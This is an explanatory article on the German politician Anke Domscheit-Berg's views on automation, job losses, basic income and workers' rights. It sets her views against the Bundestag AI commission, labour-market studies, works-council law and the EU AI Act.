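# Anke Domscheit-Berg on AI, automation and the future of work

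## Who Anke Domscheit-Berg is and where she has spoken about work

Anke Domscheit-Berg, born in East Germany in 1968, is a German digital-policy politician and writer. From October 2017 to March 2025 she sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, for the socialist party The Left (Die Linke), and spoke for it on internet policy. She argues that automation will destroy more jobs than it creates, but that this will harm society only if the gains stay with a few people. She proposes sharing out paid work, redistributing wealth and introducing a basic income, a regular payment to every person without a means test or a duty to work. Germany's existing benefit for jobseekers depends on what recipients own and earn, and the state can cut payments to people who turn down work.

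Much of what carries Domscheit-Berg's name on this subject is shared with others. She wrote one of the main texts with four other people, and other documents express the position of her whole parliamentary group. Identifying her own views on automation therefore requires checking who wrote or said each thing.

### From consulting to parliament

She came to the subject through business and IT. She began studying textile art in 1987 and switched to international business after reunification, earning a bachelor's degree in Bad Homburg and a master's at Northumbria University in Newcastle. She then spent eleven years at the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, where she mainly managed IT projects, according to London Speaker Bureau's *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, an agency profile. From 2008 to 2011 she was Director Government Relations at Microsoft Germany, where the bureau says she focused on open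 government and the use of Web 2.0, the interactive web, in public administration. After that she worked for herself as a writer, speaker and entrepreneur. She knew corporate IT first-hand but was not a labour economist, so her forecasts of job losses had to rest on other people's research.

Domscheit-Berg belonged to the Greens before joining the Pirate Party, which campaigned mainly on internet freedom and transparency, in May 2012. She chaired its Brandenburg branch for about a year, ran unsuccessfully for the Bundestag and the European Parliament, and left in September 2014. From June to October 2017 she worked part-time for Petra Sitte, a Left MP who is credited alongside her on several joint texts. That autumn she won a Bundestag seat on The Left's Brandenburg list without being a party member. She joined the party only in April 2021, and won a second term later that year. She was therefore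 an independent in The Left's parliamentary group when she gave her main lecture on automation in 2018 and throughout the parliamentary commission on AI, and her statements from those years can't be taken as party doctrine.

She did not stand again in 2025. In heise online's *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, an interview with the computer magazine c't, she said that nobody should serve more than two terms, because overworked MPs risk losing touch with ordinary life. Asked which two or three digital decisions mattered most for the next government, she named cyber security and digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on suppliers such as Microsoft. She said she was proud of shaping a left-wing digital policy, funding for repair cafés, and better reporting on the sustainability of federal IT. Jobs and automation did not come up in the interview. She planned to return to freelance writing and talks,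 mainly on digital policy, and perhaps to do some consulting.

That interview is slightly at odds with an earlier biography for the OECD's network of parliamentarians, which lists the future of work first among the topics she had focused on for many years, ahead of digital education, privacy and open government. Both can be accurate, since she could have cared about the subject for years while spending her time in parliament on others. Her best-known questions to the government concerned the share of open-source software in federal contracts and lobbying by SAP and Microsoft. Work seems to have been a smaller part of her parliamentary activity than the biography would suggest, though this is hard to quantify.

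### Her part in the Enquete commission on AI

An Enquete commission is a study commission in which members of the Bundestag sit alongside outside experts. It investigates a subject and recommends what lawmakers should do, but cannot pass laws itself. The commission on AI had 19 MPs and 19 experts and worked from 2018 to 2020. Schröder and Röspel (2020), both members, count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. They put the length of the final report, published on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag paper 19/23700, at about 800 pages.

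The commission considered only AI systems already in use or realistic within a few years. Its members thought AI was very unlikely to come close to human abilities in the short or medium term. This was two years before ChatGPT, and the assumption looks dated at the end of 2026. They had a much weaker technology in mind, which matters when citing the commission for or against Domscheit-Berg's forecast.

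Six project groups did most of the detailed work, each producing its own part of the report with its own recommendations. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list of 12 June 2020, shows how The Left divided up its seats:

| Project group | Party of the chair | The Left's member | The Left's deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the economy | CDU/CSU | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
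| AI and the state | The Left (Domscheit-Berg) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Katharina Zweig |
| AI and health | Greens | Petra Sitte | Achim Kessler |
| AI and work, education, research | SPD | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| AI and mobility | FDP | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Andreas Wagner |
| AI and media | AfD | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig |

Domscheit-Berg chaired the group on the state, which dealt with public administration, smart cities, internal and external security, and IT security. Biographical accounts describe her as a deputy member of the commission. The membership list neither confirms nor refutes this, because it marks deputies separately for each project group, and it does not mark her as a deputy in either of hers. Her second group, on mobility, was more closely related to jobs, since it covered driverless cars and she had already named professional drivers among the workers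 under threat.

The group on work examined most of the topics that matter for her argument, including the effects of AI on employment, skills and working conditions. It also studied platform work, which is paid tasks arranged through an online platform that usually treats the worker as self-employed. A courier who gets orders through an app may therefore have no paid holiday and no claim to the minimum wage. The group also covered co-determination (Mitbestimmung), employees' legal right to take part in company decisions, including some about technology. In a German company, employees exercise much of this right through the works council (Betriebsrat), which they elect to represent them to the employer. Works councils are legally separate from trade unions, although many council members belong to one.

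Tatti and Butollo held The Left's seats in that group, so its chapter is poor evidence for Domscheit-Berg's own opinions. Domscheit-Berg, an MP for The Left on the same commission, expected a shortage of jobs. But in *Das knappe Gut Arbeit*, a book about labour shortages, the commission expert Butollo argues that automation creates more and more work and that the coming conflicts will be about overload.

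The final report contains 71 dissenting statements (Sondervoten), in which members record their disagreement with the majority, and six replies to them. The main text gives the position that the majority could accept. The work group's interim summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), also sets out the majority's view and leaves the dissent for the final report. Readers looking for The Left's position have to go to the dissenting statements and check the names under each one to find Domscheit-Berg's.

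Schröder and Röspel's compilation also calls for some caution. Schröder had been on the national executive of the service-sector union ver.di until September 2019, and Röspel, a Social Democrat, had chaired the work group. They reprinted passages of the report word for word for a trade-union readership, and they list Schröder's personal preferences among their criteria for choosing them. Their extracts are reliable for the commission's wording but less reliable as a guide to the balance of the 800-page report.

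### The lecture, the manifesto and the motions

The best evidence of her own views on work is a lecture she gave at a conference in Tutzing, Bavaria, held from 16 to 18 March 2018. A Protestant academy there had invited politicians, trade unionists, researchers and a Microsoft personnel director to discuss the digital economy and the welfare state. She spoke about digitalisation as an industrial revolution and said society underestimated its consequences because "a large part of the elites" did not understand what was happening. She expected large-scale job losses and did not see full employment as a long-term vision. She argued that the digital revolution needed a social revolution to match it, with a basic income and a redistribution of wealth.

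AI was only one of seven technologies on her list, along with 3D printing, robotics, genome editing, blockchain, virtual reality and the internet of things. Her forecast was about digital technology in general, and she made it years before chatbots that write text and code were in common use. She therefore cannot claim to have foreseen the particular systems of the 2020s, and weak effects from a single technology such as blockchain would not refute her forecast.

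The account of the lecture comes from the organiser. Evangelische Akademie Tutzing's *Arbeit 4.0* (2018) gives almost all of it in reported speech, with only a few phrases in quotation marks. It is good evidence of the positions she took, but much weaker evidence of her exact words. Two features call for particular care:

- The summary attributes a very wide range of possible job losses to her own assessment without naming a study. A reader cannot tell whether she was endorsing the whole range or reporting what different researchers had found.
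- German has a special verb form for reported speech, and the summary uses it for most of her claims. A sentence about robots that make diagnoses and transplant organs is in the ordinary form, which leaves it unclear whether the claim is hers or the summariser's gloss.

Her longest text on work is the #digitallinks manifesto, a ten-point digital agenda for The Left that she wrote with Katja Kipping, Julia Schramm, Petra Sitte and Martin Delius. Leibiger (2019) reprinted it in *Digitale Revolution und Gesellschaft*, a volume from a workshop in Dresden in June 2019. Sitte, also The Left's lead member on the Enquete commission, represented the authors on the podium there. Leibiger reports that the discussion was lively but strayed somewhat from the manifesto.

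The manifesto is older than the workshop, but its exact date is uncertain. It puts the number of people online at 3.43 billion, a good half of humanity, and the computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker said at Tutzing that half of humanity was online in 2017. The manifesto also mocks the CDU and the FDP for promising full employment, which the CDU did in its 2017 election campaign. It therefore seems likely that the manifesto dates from around 2017, about when Domscheit-Berg entered the Bundestag and perhaps before the lecture.

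The second of the ten points, headed "good work, not constant work", is about work, and the sixth, on redistribution and social security, returns to the subject. The fourth point, on democracy, calls for democratic control over algorithms that make serious decisions. It also states that giving a human the final say is not enough if hard-to-understand software has prepared the decision. The same concern applies to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, such as an app that hands out deliveries and scores each courier's speed.

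Because the manifesto has five authors, it is impossible to say who wrote which sentence. But basic income, redistribution, a fairer division of paid work and scorn for full employment as a goal also appear in the lecture, so it is reasonable to treat them as Domscheit-Berg's own convictions. The heading of the manifesto's sixth point, that digital revolution needs social revolution, is close to her line at Tutzing, and the OECD biography uses the same pairing to describe her work. It is safer to call the manifesto's 30-hour week a joint demand, since the summary of the lecture has only the general idea that society must distribute paid work better.

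Motions (Anträge), in which a parliamentary group asks the Bundestag to adopt a position or call on the government to act, are further removed from her personal views. The most relevant is a 2023 motion for sustainable and socially just regulation of AI, which The Left put forward while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), the committee report on the motion, lists Sitte first, Domscheit-Berg second and Nicole Gohlke third, followed by other MPs and the whole parliamentary group. Domscheit-Berg's signature is good evidence that she supported the text, but not that she wrote it, and the order of names, if anything, slightly suggests that Sitte took the lead. The Bundestag's plenary record lists Domscheit-Berg as first signatory of a motion on another subject, which MPs debated together with an FDP motion on IT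 security.

She was also a full member of the Bundestag's Digital Committee. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) includes her in the membership list for a public hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. The *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists a report on the labour ministry's think tank for digital work on the committee's agenda that November. She kept her seat after The Left lost its status as a full parliamentary group, and the *Protokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) lists her and Sitte as the members for the smaller "Gruppe Die Linke". These records show that she was a member when the committee dealt with AI and digital work, but they are not evidence of her views on either.

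## Why she expects automation to destroy more jobs than it creates

Domscheit-Berg argues that technology could eliminate a large share of today's jobs and that new jobs may not make up the loss. The published summary of her March 2018 lecture in Tutzing gives her figures for the first claim but none for the second.

### The steps of the argument

She began by arguing that several technologies were advancing at once and, judging by the previous ten years, ever faster. According to Evangelische Akademie Tutzing, she said 12 to 47 percent of jobs could be lost and thought the rest would change. She also expected new occupations that nobody had a name for yet, but feared there would not be enough of them.

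Her most concrete example was driving. Citing estimates, she said that self-driving vehicles could affect up to 800,000 professional drivers within ten years, or by 2028. "Affect" could mean that a driver loses a job, retires without a successor, or stays in the cab to supervise the software. In construction, she expected faster and cheaper building with fewer workers and different skills. She also named laboratories, law firms and banks, and thought even painters, composers and singers faced competition from machines. She added that platforms were replacing employers.

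She considered jobs safe if they involve looking after other people or need social and interdisciplinary skills. If care, teaching and similar work grow fast enough, they could employ many of the people whom machines displace. The summary contains no estimate of how far this work could grow, which leaves a gap in the argument.

Her complaint that much of the elite does not understand digitalisation is not evidence for her forecast. Her audience already knew the alarming numbers, because Wolfgang Thierse, a former president of the Bundestag who led the academy's Political Club, had opened the conference by citing forecasts that more than forty percent of German jobs were at risk.

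She also feared that people who worry about their livelihoods become more radical, which would endanger democracy. This could happen even if her forecast is wrong, since people can fear for a job they never lose, so frightening forecasts are also a risk. Thierse closed the conference by advising against apocalyptic talk, because he wanted to motivate the less educated half of the population.

### Where the 12 and the 47 percent come from

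The two ends of her range match two well-known studies. The upper figure is the result of Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zika, Hassemer and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Federal Employment Agency's research institute, the IAB, summarises that result as meaning that machines could completely take over 47 percent of the American jobs of 2010 within one to two decades. The lower figure matches an estimate for Germany that Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) of the ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, produced for the federal labour ministry.

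Her range therefore combines figures from two countries and two methods. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn also applied the American ratings to German occupations and got 42 percent, which may be the figure Thierse meant. A range for Germany alone would be 12 to 42 percent.

Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. They had experts judge whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations, and trained a statistical model on the answers. The model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automated, based on how much manual dexterity, creativity and social intelligence the work requires. They counted everyone in an occupation as being at high risk if its probability exceeded 70 percent. The ZEW researchers instead estimated a probability for each person's job, using a survey in which workers described their tasks, and applied the same 70 percent threshold.

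The results differ so much because people with the same job title do different things. Suppose a country has 100 bookkeepers and the model gives bookkeeping a 90 percent probability of automation. The first method puts all 100 in the high-risk group. But if 75 of them also advise clients, train colleagues or negotiate with suppliers, the second method may count only the other 25, even though the technology is the same.

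Both methods measure automation potential, the share of jobs that existing technology could in principle take over. Neither accounts for whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker, whether the law would allow the replacement, or how many new jobs would appear. It would therefore be wrong to read the 12 and 47 percent figures as cautious and pessimistic forecasts of job losses.

About 45 million people were in work in Germany in 2018. Applied to that number, the percentages give the following:

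| Estimate | What the researchers rated | Share at high risk | Out of 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, United States | Whole occupations | 47% | 21.2 million |
| Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn, Germany | Whole occupations | 42% | 18.9 million |
| Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn, Germany | Individual workers' tasks | 12% | 5.4 million |

The top and bottom rows differ by almost 16 million people, mostly because of the choice of method. If all the jobs in the bottom row disappeared without replacement, that would still be a severe shock.

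The IAB measures the share of employees in occupations where technology could do at least 70 percent of the tasks. Zika and colleagues put it at 38 percent in 2022, up from 34 percent in 2019. This measure also classifies whole occupations, which probably helps explain why it is closer to the upper figures. The rise supports Domscheit-Berg's view that the technology is advancing quickly. But the same researchers report that occupations with a high potential for automation had not lost jobs in the past. Employment in them had tended to grow more slowly, though in some it had grown strongly. The work they cite for this dates from 2020, so it doesn't show what newer AI will do, but it is a good reason not to equate potential for automation with job losses. In bidt's *How is artificial intelligence changing our working world?*, the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer makes a similar point: forecasters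 have often expected half of all jobs to disappear before long, and this has not happened.

### Speed and the limits of retraining

In the lecture, Domscheit-Berg said only that new jobs might not compensate for the loss. The joint #digitallinks manifesto in Leibiger is much more definite. It accepts that the steam-powered loom destroyed jobs and created others, but it considers the speed at which jobs disappear without equal replacement in the digital revolution historically unique. It says that new jobs in computing and robotics cannot make up for this at all, and that anyone who still claims more training can simply end unemployment is lying.

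Speed matters because workers whose trade collapses in five years have to find other work mid-career, whereas most could retire from it if the decline took forty. The five authors do not measure that speed, however. Introducing a technology also takes much longer than inventing it. Zika and colleagues compare AI with electrification and note that firms may need years of investment and reorganisation before they see the full productivity gains.

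The manifesto also considers too few sources of new jobs. Economists who expect employment to hold up rely mainly on consumer spending rather than robot factories. They argue that higher productivity raises incomes, and that people spend the extra money on other things, including services that are hard to automate. The manifesto is right that the technology sector can't replace all the lost jobs by itself. In the IAB's AI scenario, IT and information services gain only about 110,000 jobs over 15 years, while business services lose about 120,000. Total employment stays level largely because new business models create work across the economy.

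The IAB economist Enzo Weber offers a useful test of the claim about retraining. Weber (2023), in *Digitalisierung und Regulierung am Arbeitsmarkt*, describes an older simulation in which digitalisation destroys about 1.5 million German jobs by 2025 and creates almost exactly as many. Behind the balanced total is a large shift between levels of skill:

- Demand for complex and highly complex work rises by about 800,000 jobs.
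- Demand for skilled work at the level of a normal vocational qualification falls by about 770,000.
- Demand for unskilled work falls by about 60,000.

In a labour market like this, where jobs exist but people lack the qualifications for them, retraining is close to a full answer. If there are too few jobs overall, retraining mostly changes who gets them. The manifesto's claim about retraining is therefore true only if its claim about the total number of jobs is true.

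Even when the jobs exist, retraining is difficult. Weber calls it illusory to expect people with families to return to an apprenticeship after 20 years for a few hundred euros a month, and proposes a grant designed for mid-career adults. The manifesto also supports training and demands a legal right to it. At Tutzing, Domscheit-Berg called for lifelong learning too, with more emphasis on mathematics, computing, science and technology. That emphasis looks less safe now. A researcher interviewed in DIW Wochenbericht (2026), the weekly report of a Berlin economic institute, ranks software development as the most exposed occupation and says AI can fully or partly transform more than 83 percent of its skills.

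The manifesto predicts that the problem will be worse outside Germany, and the evidence for this is stronger than for its claims about Germany. Weber cites research that found robots had small effects on employment in developed countries but caused large losses in emerging economies. There, robots reduced employment in the industries using them by 11 percent between 2005 and 2014. Robots in developed countries reduced employment in emerging economies by a further 5 percent, because firms moved less production abroad. Other sectors in emerging economies gained jobs, which offset some of the losses.

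### Thorben Albrecht's reply

Thorben Albrecht, then State Secretary in the federal labour ministry, disagreed with Domscheit-Berg at Tutzing. "We will not run out of work," he said. He expected Germany to have about as many jobs in 2030 as in 2018, with cuts in some sectors and growth in others. He called for more composure and said that people had always debated whether work was coming to an end. Giering (2022), surveying German research on AI and work, also describes fear of job losses as a regularly recurring theme.

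He gave three reasons: demographic change and globalisation shape the labour market alongside technology; demand for workers was growing in education, health and care; and automated systems still need people. His example of the last was a school bus that will soon drive itself. He doubted that anyone should let children ride alone, so the bus would need an attendant. This is a fair reply to her point about drivers, but it covers only part of their work, since freight such as cement needs no attendant.

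Albrecht and Domscheit-Berg disagreed mainly about whether growth in some sectors would balance the losses in others. Both saw a future for care work and wanted people to learn throughout their lives. Albrecht thought the state should train people before they became unemployed.

Employment so far is more consistent with Albrecht's view, having risen from about 45 million people in 2018 to about 46 million in 2024. But total employment is a weak test of either view, because the German workforce is ageing. The IAB's baseline projection has 4.0 million jobs disappearing and 3.1 million appearing between 2023 and 2040, which would leave 0.9 million fewer people in work. Zika and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to a shortage of workers. A fall in employment in the 2030s would therefore not be enough to prove Domscheit-Berg right. Her forecast implies that a growing number of people will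 want paid work and be unable to find it.

### The German labour market in 2025 and 2026

Unemployment has risen by 580,000 people since 2022, according to Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency (*Almanya’da yapay zekanın 15 yılda 800 bin işi değiştirmesi bekleniyor*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, 10 November 2026). But the economy has been weak, and she did not blame AI for the whole rise. She expected a shortage of skilled workers to be the country's biggest problem within five years, because Germany loses a net 500,000 workers a year to ageing. At that rate, in about eleven years the workforce would shrink by 5.4 million, the bottom of Domscheit-Berg's range. Automation on that scale could then fill gaps rather than put people out of work, if the people and the vacancies matched.

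The deadline for the forecast about drivers is still more than a year away. German haulage firms have complained for much of the 2020s that they can't find enough drivers, which would be surprising if software were already replacing large numbers of them. The shortage also means that the first driverless lorries may replace retiring drivers before putting anyone out of work.

German officials have mostly rejected her forecast. In August 2026 the federal government said it saw no systematic job cuts through AI and no deliberate hiring freeze (heise online, *KI am Arbeitsplatz*, 2026). At the government's digital summit in November, labour minister Alexander Schweitzer said the opportunities were much greater than the worries and announced an online AI course for early 2027. Weber told the summit that AI would not reduce the overall need for workers, and pointed out that the number of highly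 qualified employees had grown strongly since 2022 (Knauth, *Arbeitsmarkt*, 2026). A week later Nahles predicted in an interview that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years and create a similar number (Rhein-Zeitung, *Nahles*, 2026).

Her figure fits the IAB's AI scenario, in which about 1.6 million jobs are either created or cut, and is unrelated to the 800,000 drivers of 2018. Before counting any new jobs, the predicted loss is less than 2 percent of the 46 million people in work and about a seventh of the 5.4 million at the bottom of Domscheit-Berg's range.

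These official statements should count for less than their number suggests. Weber co-wrote the IAB scenario, and Nahles runs the agency to which the IAB belongs, so their forecasts are probably not independent. The scenario also depends on optimistic assumptions. In it, AI raises annual economic growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Zika and colleagues present the scenario as a way to gauge orders of magnitude, not as an accurate prediction. In a briefing on AI and the loss of skills, the Austrian parliament objects that no such growth is currently visible and considers job losses likely in the near future. The German government is also divided. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said that AI would replace many programming jobs and that call-centre staff were in danger too, according to Basic Tutorials' *Digital Minister Wildberger*.

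Companies' expectations are closer to Domscheit-Berg's. In *Mehr KI, weniger Jobs?*, Wohlrabe (2025) analysed a survey of German firms by the ifo Institute in Munich. AI's direct effects on employment were still small, but many more firms expected an effect within five years, mainly through job cuts. Managers can misjudge this. In *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job*, Reinboth (2026) recalls that the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that AI would replace 700 customer-service jobs, and that it is now hiring for customer service again. He finds no measurable effect of AI on the labour market as a whole, and German firms that use a lot of AI seem to advertise more new jobs than others.

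### Young workers in exposed jobs

Total employment figures can hide losses among people who are just starting to look for work. A firm that stops recruiting juniors doesn't have to dismiss anyone, so the change may hardly show in overall employment for years. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers, though they did not find widespread displacement. The Banque de France similarly reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly dropped.

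Domscheit-Berg was right to include office and professional work among the jobs under threat, when much of the debate was about factories and lorries. Nahles now expects banks, insurers and business services to suffer most, and says graduates are taking longer to find a first job, partly because of the weak economy. But this is a much narrower problem than a general shortage of work. It would support Domscheit-Berg's larger forecast if these graduates still lacked suitable jobs several years later, or if experienced workers were affected too.

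## Workers' rights, co-determination and surveillance at work

### Platforms in place of employers

According to Evangelische Akademie Tutzing's summary of her lecture there, Domscheit-Berg was also worried that platforms were replacing employers and turning employees into suppliers who compete worldwide without a fixed income, a minimum wage or paid holiday. For example, a translator in Leipzig who finds work through a website may have to bid against translators in much cheaper countries, and earns nothing in a week without orders. Domscheit-Berg called for legal reforms and new international standards, but the summary gives no details of either.

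The five-author #digitallinks manifesto in Leibiger is more specific. It calls for strong support for unions among delivery drivers and click and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. It would make platforms pay social contributions whenever the platform, the client or the worker is based in Europe. It also suggests minimum fees as a first step for Germany's more than two million self-employed people without staff.

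The rule on contributions is very broad. If a firm in Munich hires a designer in Manila through an American platform, the platform would owe contributions because the client is in Europe. The paper does not specify which country's pension or health insurance would receive the money, or what the designer would get in return.

The general idea was much less controversial than her forecast of job losses. Thorben Albrecht, who rejected that forecast at the same conference, also wanted platforms to help pay for workers' social protection. Christiane Benner, then deputy leader of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, called for minimum standards for crowd workers. She described co-determination as the secret of German success and was confident that employees could help shape digital work. The sociologist Kerstin Jürgens pointed to the main obstacle, which is that platforms do not see themselves as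 employers and so, by their logic, have no employees to protect.

The law has since moved towards Domscheit-Berg's position. In December 2020 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who checked product displays in shops and petrol stations for a platform was an employee. He had taken on almost 3,000 small jobs in eleven months. Under an EU directive of 2024, courts must presume that platform workers are employees if the facts suggest that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also allows only a human to decide to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. It covers only work done in the EU, so it could not help the designer in Manila.

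### Why a human at the end is not enough

The manifesto objects to relying on a human to have the final say over an algorithm's output. It makes this point about algorithms in general, using Google and Facebook as examples, but recruitment is also a good example of the problem.

Suppose 400 people apply for six jobs. Software scores the applications and passes the best 20 to a recruiter, who reads them carefully and chooses six. A human makes the final decision, but nobody reads the other 380. Now suppose the software was trained on the firm's past hires, few of whom had taken a career break, and therefore marks down anyone with a gap in their CV. If 60 applicants have such a gap and are as good as the rest, about three of them should be in the top 20, but with the penalty there may be none. The recruiter sees 20 good candidates and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

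The recruiter would notice this only by knowing that gaps lower the score or by reading some of the rejected applications. The manifesto therefore calls for procedures that the people affected can understand and correct and, for systems based on machine learning, transparency about the data.

In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the Enquete commission similarly concluded that the stronger the evidence that officials in public administration usually follow a system's recommendation, the more the recommendation itself counts as a burden on the citizen and the more likely it is to need a legal basis. The European Court of Justice applied comparable reasoning to the German credit agency Schufa in December 2023. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the court held that calculating a credit score is already such a decision if a bank relies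 heavily on the score. An employer who almost always follows a ranking could face the same objection.

However, removing the software would not necessarily make hiring fairer. A recruiter with 400 applications would have to skim them, and might also hold a career break against people. Explaining scores to individual applicants has limits too. An applicant who learns that she lost ten points for a gap understands her own case better, but she can't tell whether the software puts women in general at a disadvantage. Someone with access to the data and the expertise to interpret it has to compare the results for many applicants. In a German company, the works council is an obvious candidate.

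*KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom, describes AI applications for almost every stage of employment.

### What the Enquete commission recommended

The manifesto warns against software for co-determination in companies that merely lets staff manage a shortage. For example, an app might let nurses on an understaffed hospital ward vote on who covers the empty night shifts, but give them no say in how many nurses the hospital employs.

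The Enquete's project group on work, in which Domscheit-Berg did not sit, dealt with the subject in more detail. In the interim summary that the Deutscher Bundestag published in September 2020, the majority saw a narrow line between software that supports people and software that limits their freedom to decide. In the second case, work can become more intense and control stricter, and employees' experience can lose its value. Because learning systems keep changing after a company installs them, the majority wanted co-determination to cover their design, use and further development. Employees and their representatives should have:

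- a say in the purpose and settings of an AI system from the start, and later in how the company evaluates it
- influence over the amount and intensity of work that results from it
- a right to propose training and to take part in decisions about it
- easy access to outside experts, at the employer's or the public's expense

The majority wanted humans to keep deciding personnel matters. It opposed collecting data for automated personnel software that people can't consciously control, such as, it seems, involuntary facial movements used to score applicants. It also wanted companies to tell people which kinds of data such software uses, for what purpose and by what logic.

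According to the manifesto, requiring humans to decide is too weak a safeguard. But the majority combined this requirement with duties to inform people, check data quality and involve employees early, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. In the example of the 400 applicants, a works council that had helped to choose the criteria could have asked about career breaks before the software rejected anyone.

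Lothar Schröder, the former ver.di executive on the commission, compared its report with 21 of the union's demands. He judged that it matched 15, partly matched four and didn't match two. The partial matches include social contributions from platforms and a separate data protection law for employees. Protection for whistleblowers is one of the two demands he judged unmatched. His scoring looks generous, because he counted as a full match the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys, which a commission can support but can't bring about.

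### What works councils can do

The most important right, which is much older than this debate, comes from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act. An employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any device capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends, so it covers scheduling software that records when each worker finishes a task. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

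In June 2021, eight months after the Enquete's final report, a reform added rules on AI:

| Subject | Change in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Outside experts | If a works council has to assess AI, the law treats an expert as necessary, though the council must still agree the details with the employer |
| Planning | The employer must inform the council in good time about planned uses of AI in work processes |
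| Selection of staff | The council's rights over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also apply when AI helps to draw them up |

The first of these changes meets much of the project group's demand for expertise. The reform did less on training. Either side can now call in the conciliation board if talks fail, but the board can only mediate. Works councils also have no general right to decide how much work a company gives its staff. The nurses in the earlier example could block an app that tracked them, but they could not use section 87 to make the hospital hire more people.

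Two court cases show further limits to co-determination and data protection law. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts in a browser, so the employer could not see who used it or how. In February 2023 an administrative court in Hanover allowed Amazon to keep recording warehouse workers' performance minute by minute at its site in Winsen. The state's data protection authority had banned this, but the court accepted that Amazon needed the figures to manage its logistics and give workers feedback.

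Germany still lacks the separate law on employee data that the unions wanted. The previous government drafted one in October 2024, shortly before its coalition collapsed. According to a Bundestag paper of August 2025, the labour ministry's think tank was working on rules for employee data and platform work.

Home working raises the same questions in a more private setting. The manifesto presents working from the countryside as an opportunity that poor internet connections keep people from taking. It also demands a right to be unreachable, which would protect employees' free time but would not stop employers from using software to record every click on a laptop during working hours. Section 87 applies to such software wherever the employee works, and the 2021 reform gave works councils a say in how companies organise mobile work.

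These rights protect only people whose company has a works council, and fewer than half of private-sector employees work at such a company. A self-employed courier can't vote for a works council. The people Domscheit-Berg was most worried about at Tutzing are therefore largely outside the system Benner praised there.

### The 2023 motion

Domscheit-Berg also co-signed The Left's motion on the EU's planned AI Act, *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues, 2023). The motion demanded new rights for anyone seriously affected by an automated or partly automated decision. They would be able to demand a human review, an understandable explanation and access to the personal data behind the decision. They could also find out what would have led to a better result.

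The words "partly automated" close the gap that the manifesto identified, because the rejected applicant could invoke these rights even though a recruiter took the final decision. She could learn that she would have reached the shortlist without the gap in her CV.

Sitte and her co-signatories also wanted a complete ban on emotion recognition, which would have covered workplaces, and official checks on all high-risk systems before they reach the market. But the motion is weak on employment and offers unions little on algorithmic management. Its demand for training covers staff in public institutions and civil society but not in private companies, and it does not mention works councils or co-determination. It would ban AI that assesses schoolchildren's performance or behaviour, but it contains no equivalent ban for employees. The group was trying to influence an EU law on AI products, which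 may explain the focus.

Sitte presented the motion to the Digital Committee on 8 November 2023. The minutes, Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), show that she concentrated on facial recognition and fundamental rights. The other groups objected mainly to its general approach to regulation:

- Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) accused The Left of seeing only risks. She defended some uses of emotion recognition, citing a health project with autistic children. She also opposed classing all foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, as high-risk.
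- Parsa Marvi (SPD) supported the demands for explanations, labelling and training, but found the motion as a whole half-baked. He thought it too early to name a supervisory authority.
- Tabea Rößner (Greens) largely agreed with Marvi and wanted to ban emotion recognition too. She rejected the blanket rule for foundation models and preferred a more flexible solution.
- Maximilian Funke-Kaiser (FDP) called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology, and warned that companies would stop developing foundation models in Europe.

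The AfD also complained of overregulation, and all five groups voted against the motion, according to the Bundestag's report on the debate. Their criticism of the rule for foundation models was reasonable, since the same language model can draft a birthday card or rank job applicants, and only ranking applicants threatens anyone's livelihood. But none of the groups answered the argument about partly automated decisions, and the SPD explicitly supported the demand for understandable explanations.

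### The EU AI Act and practice in companies

The final AI Act gave The Left part of what it wanted. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers may not, for example, use software that judges call-centre workers' moods from their voices. Reading emotions would not by itself bring Kemmer's health project under the ban. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so software that analyses the tone of written messages falls outside it.

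The Act also classes most AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and personalised task allocation as high-risk. Employers must assign competent people to oversee these systems, and inform workers and their representatives before using them. People can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The motion also included a human review and information about how to get a different result. In most of these cases the provider checks its own product, without the official test that The Left had demanded.

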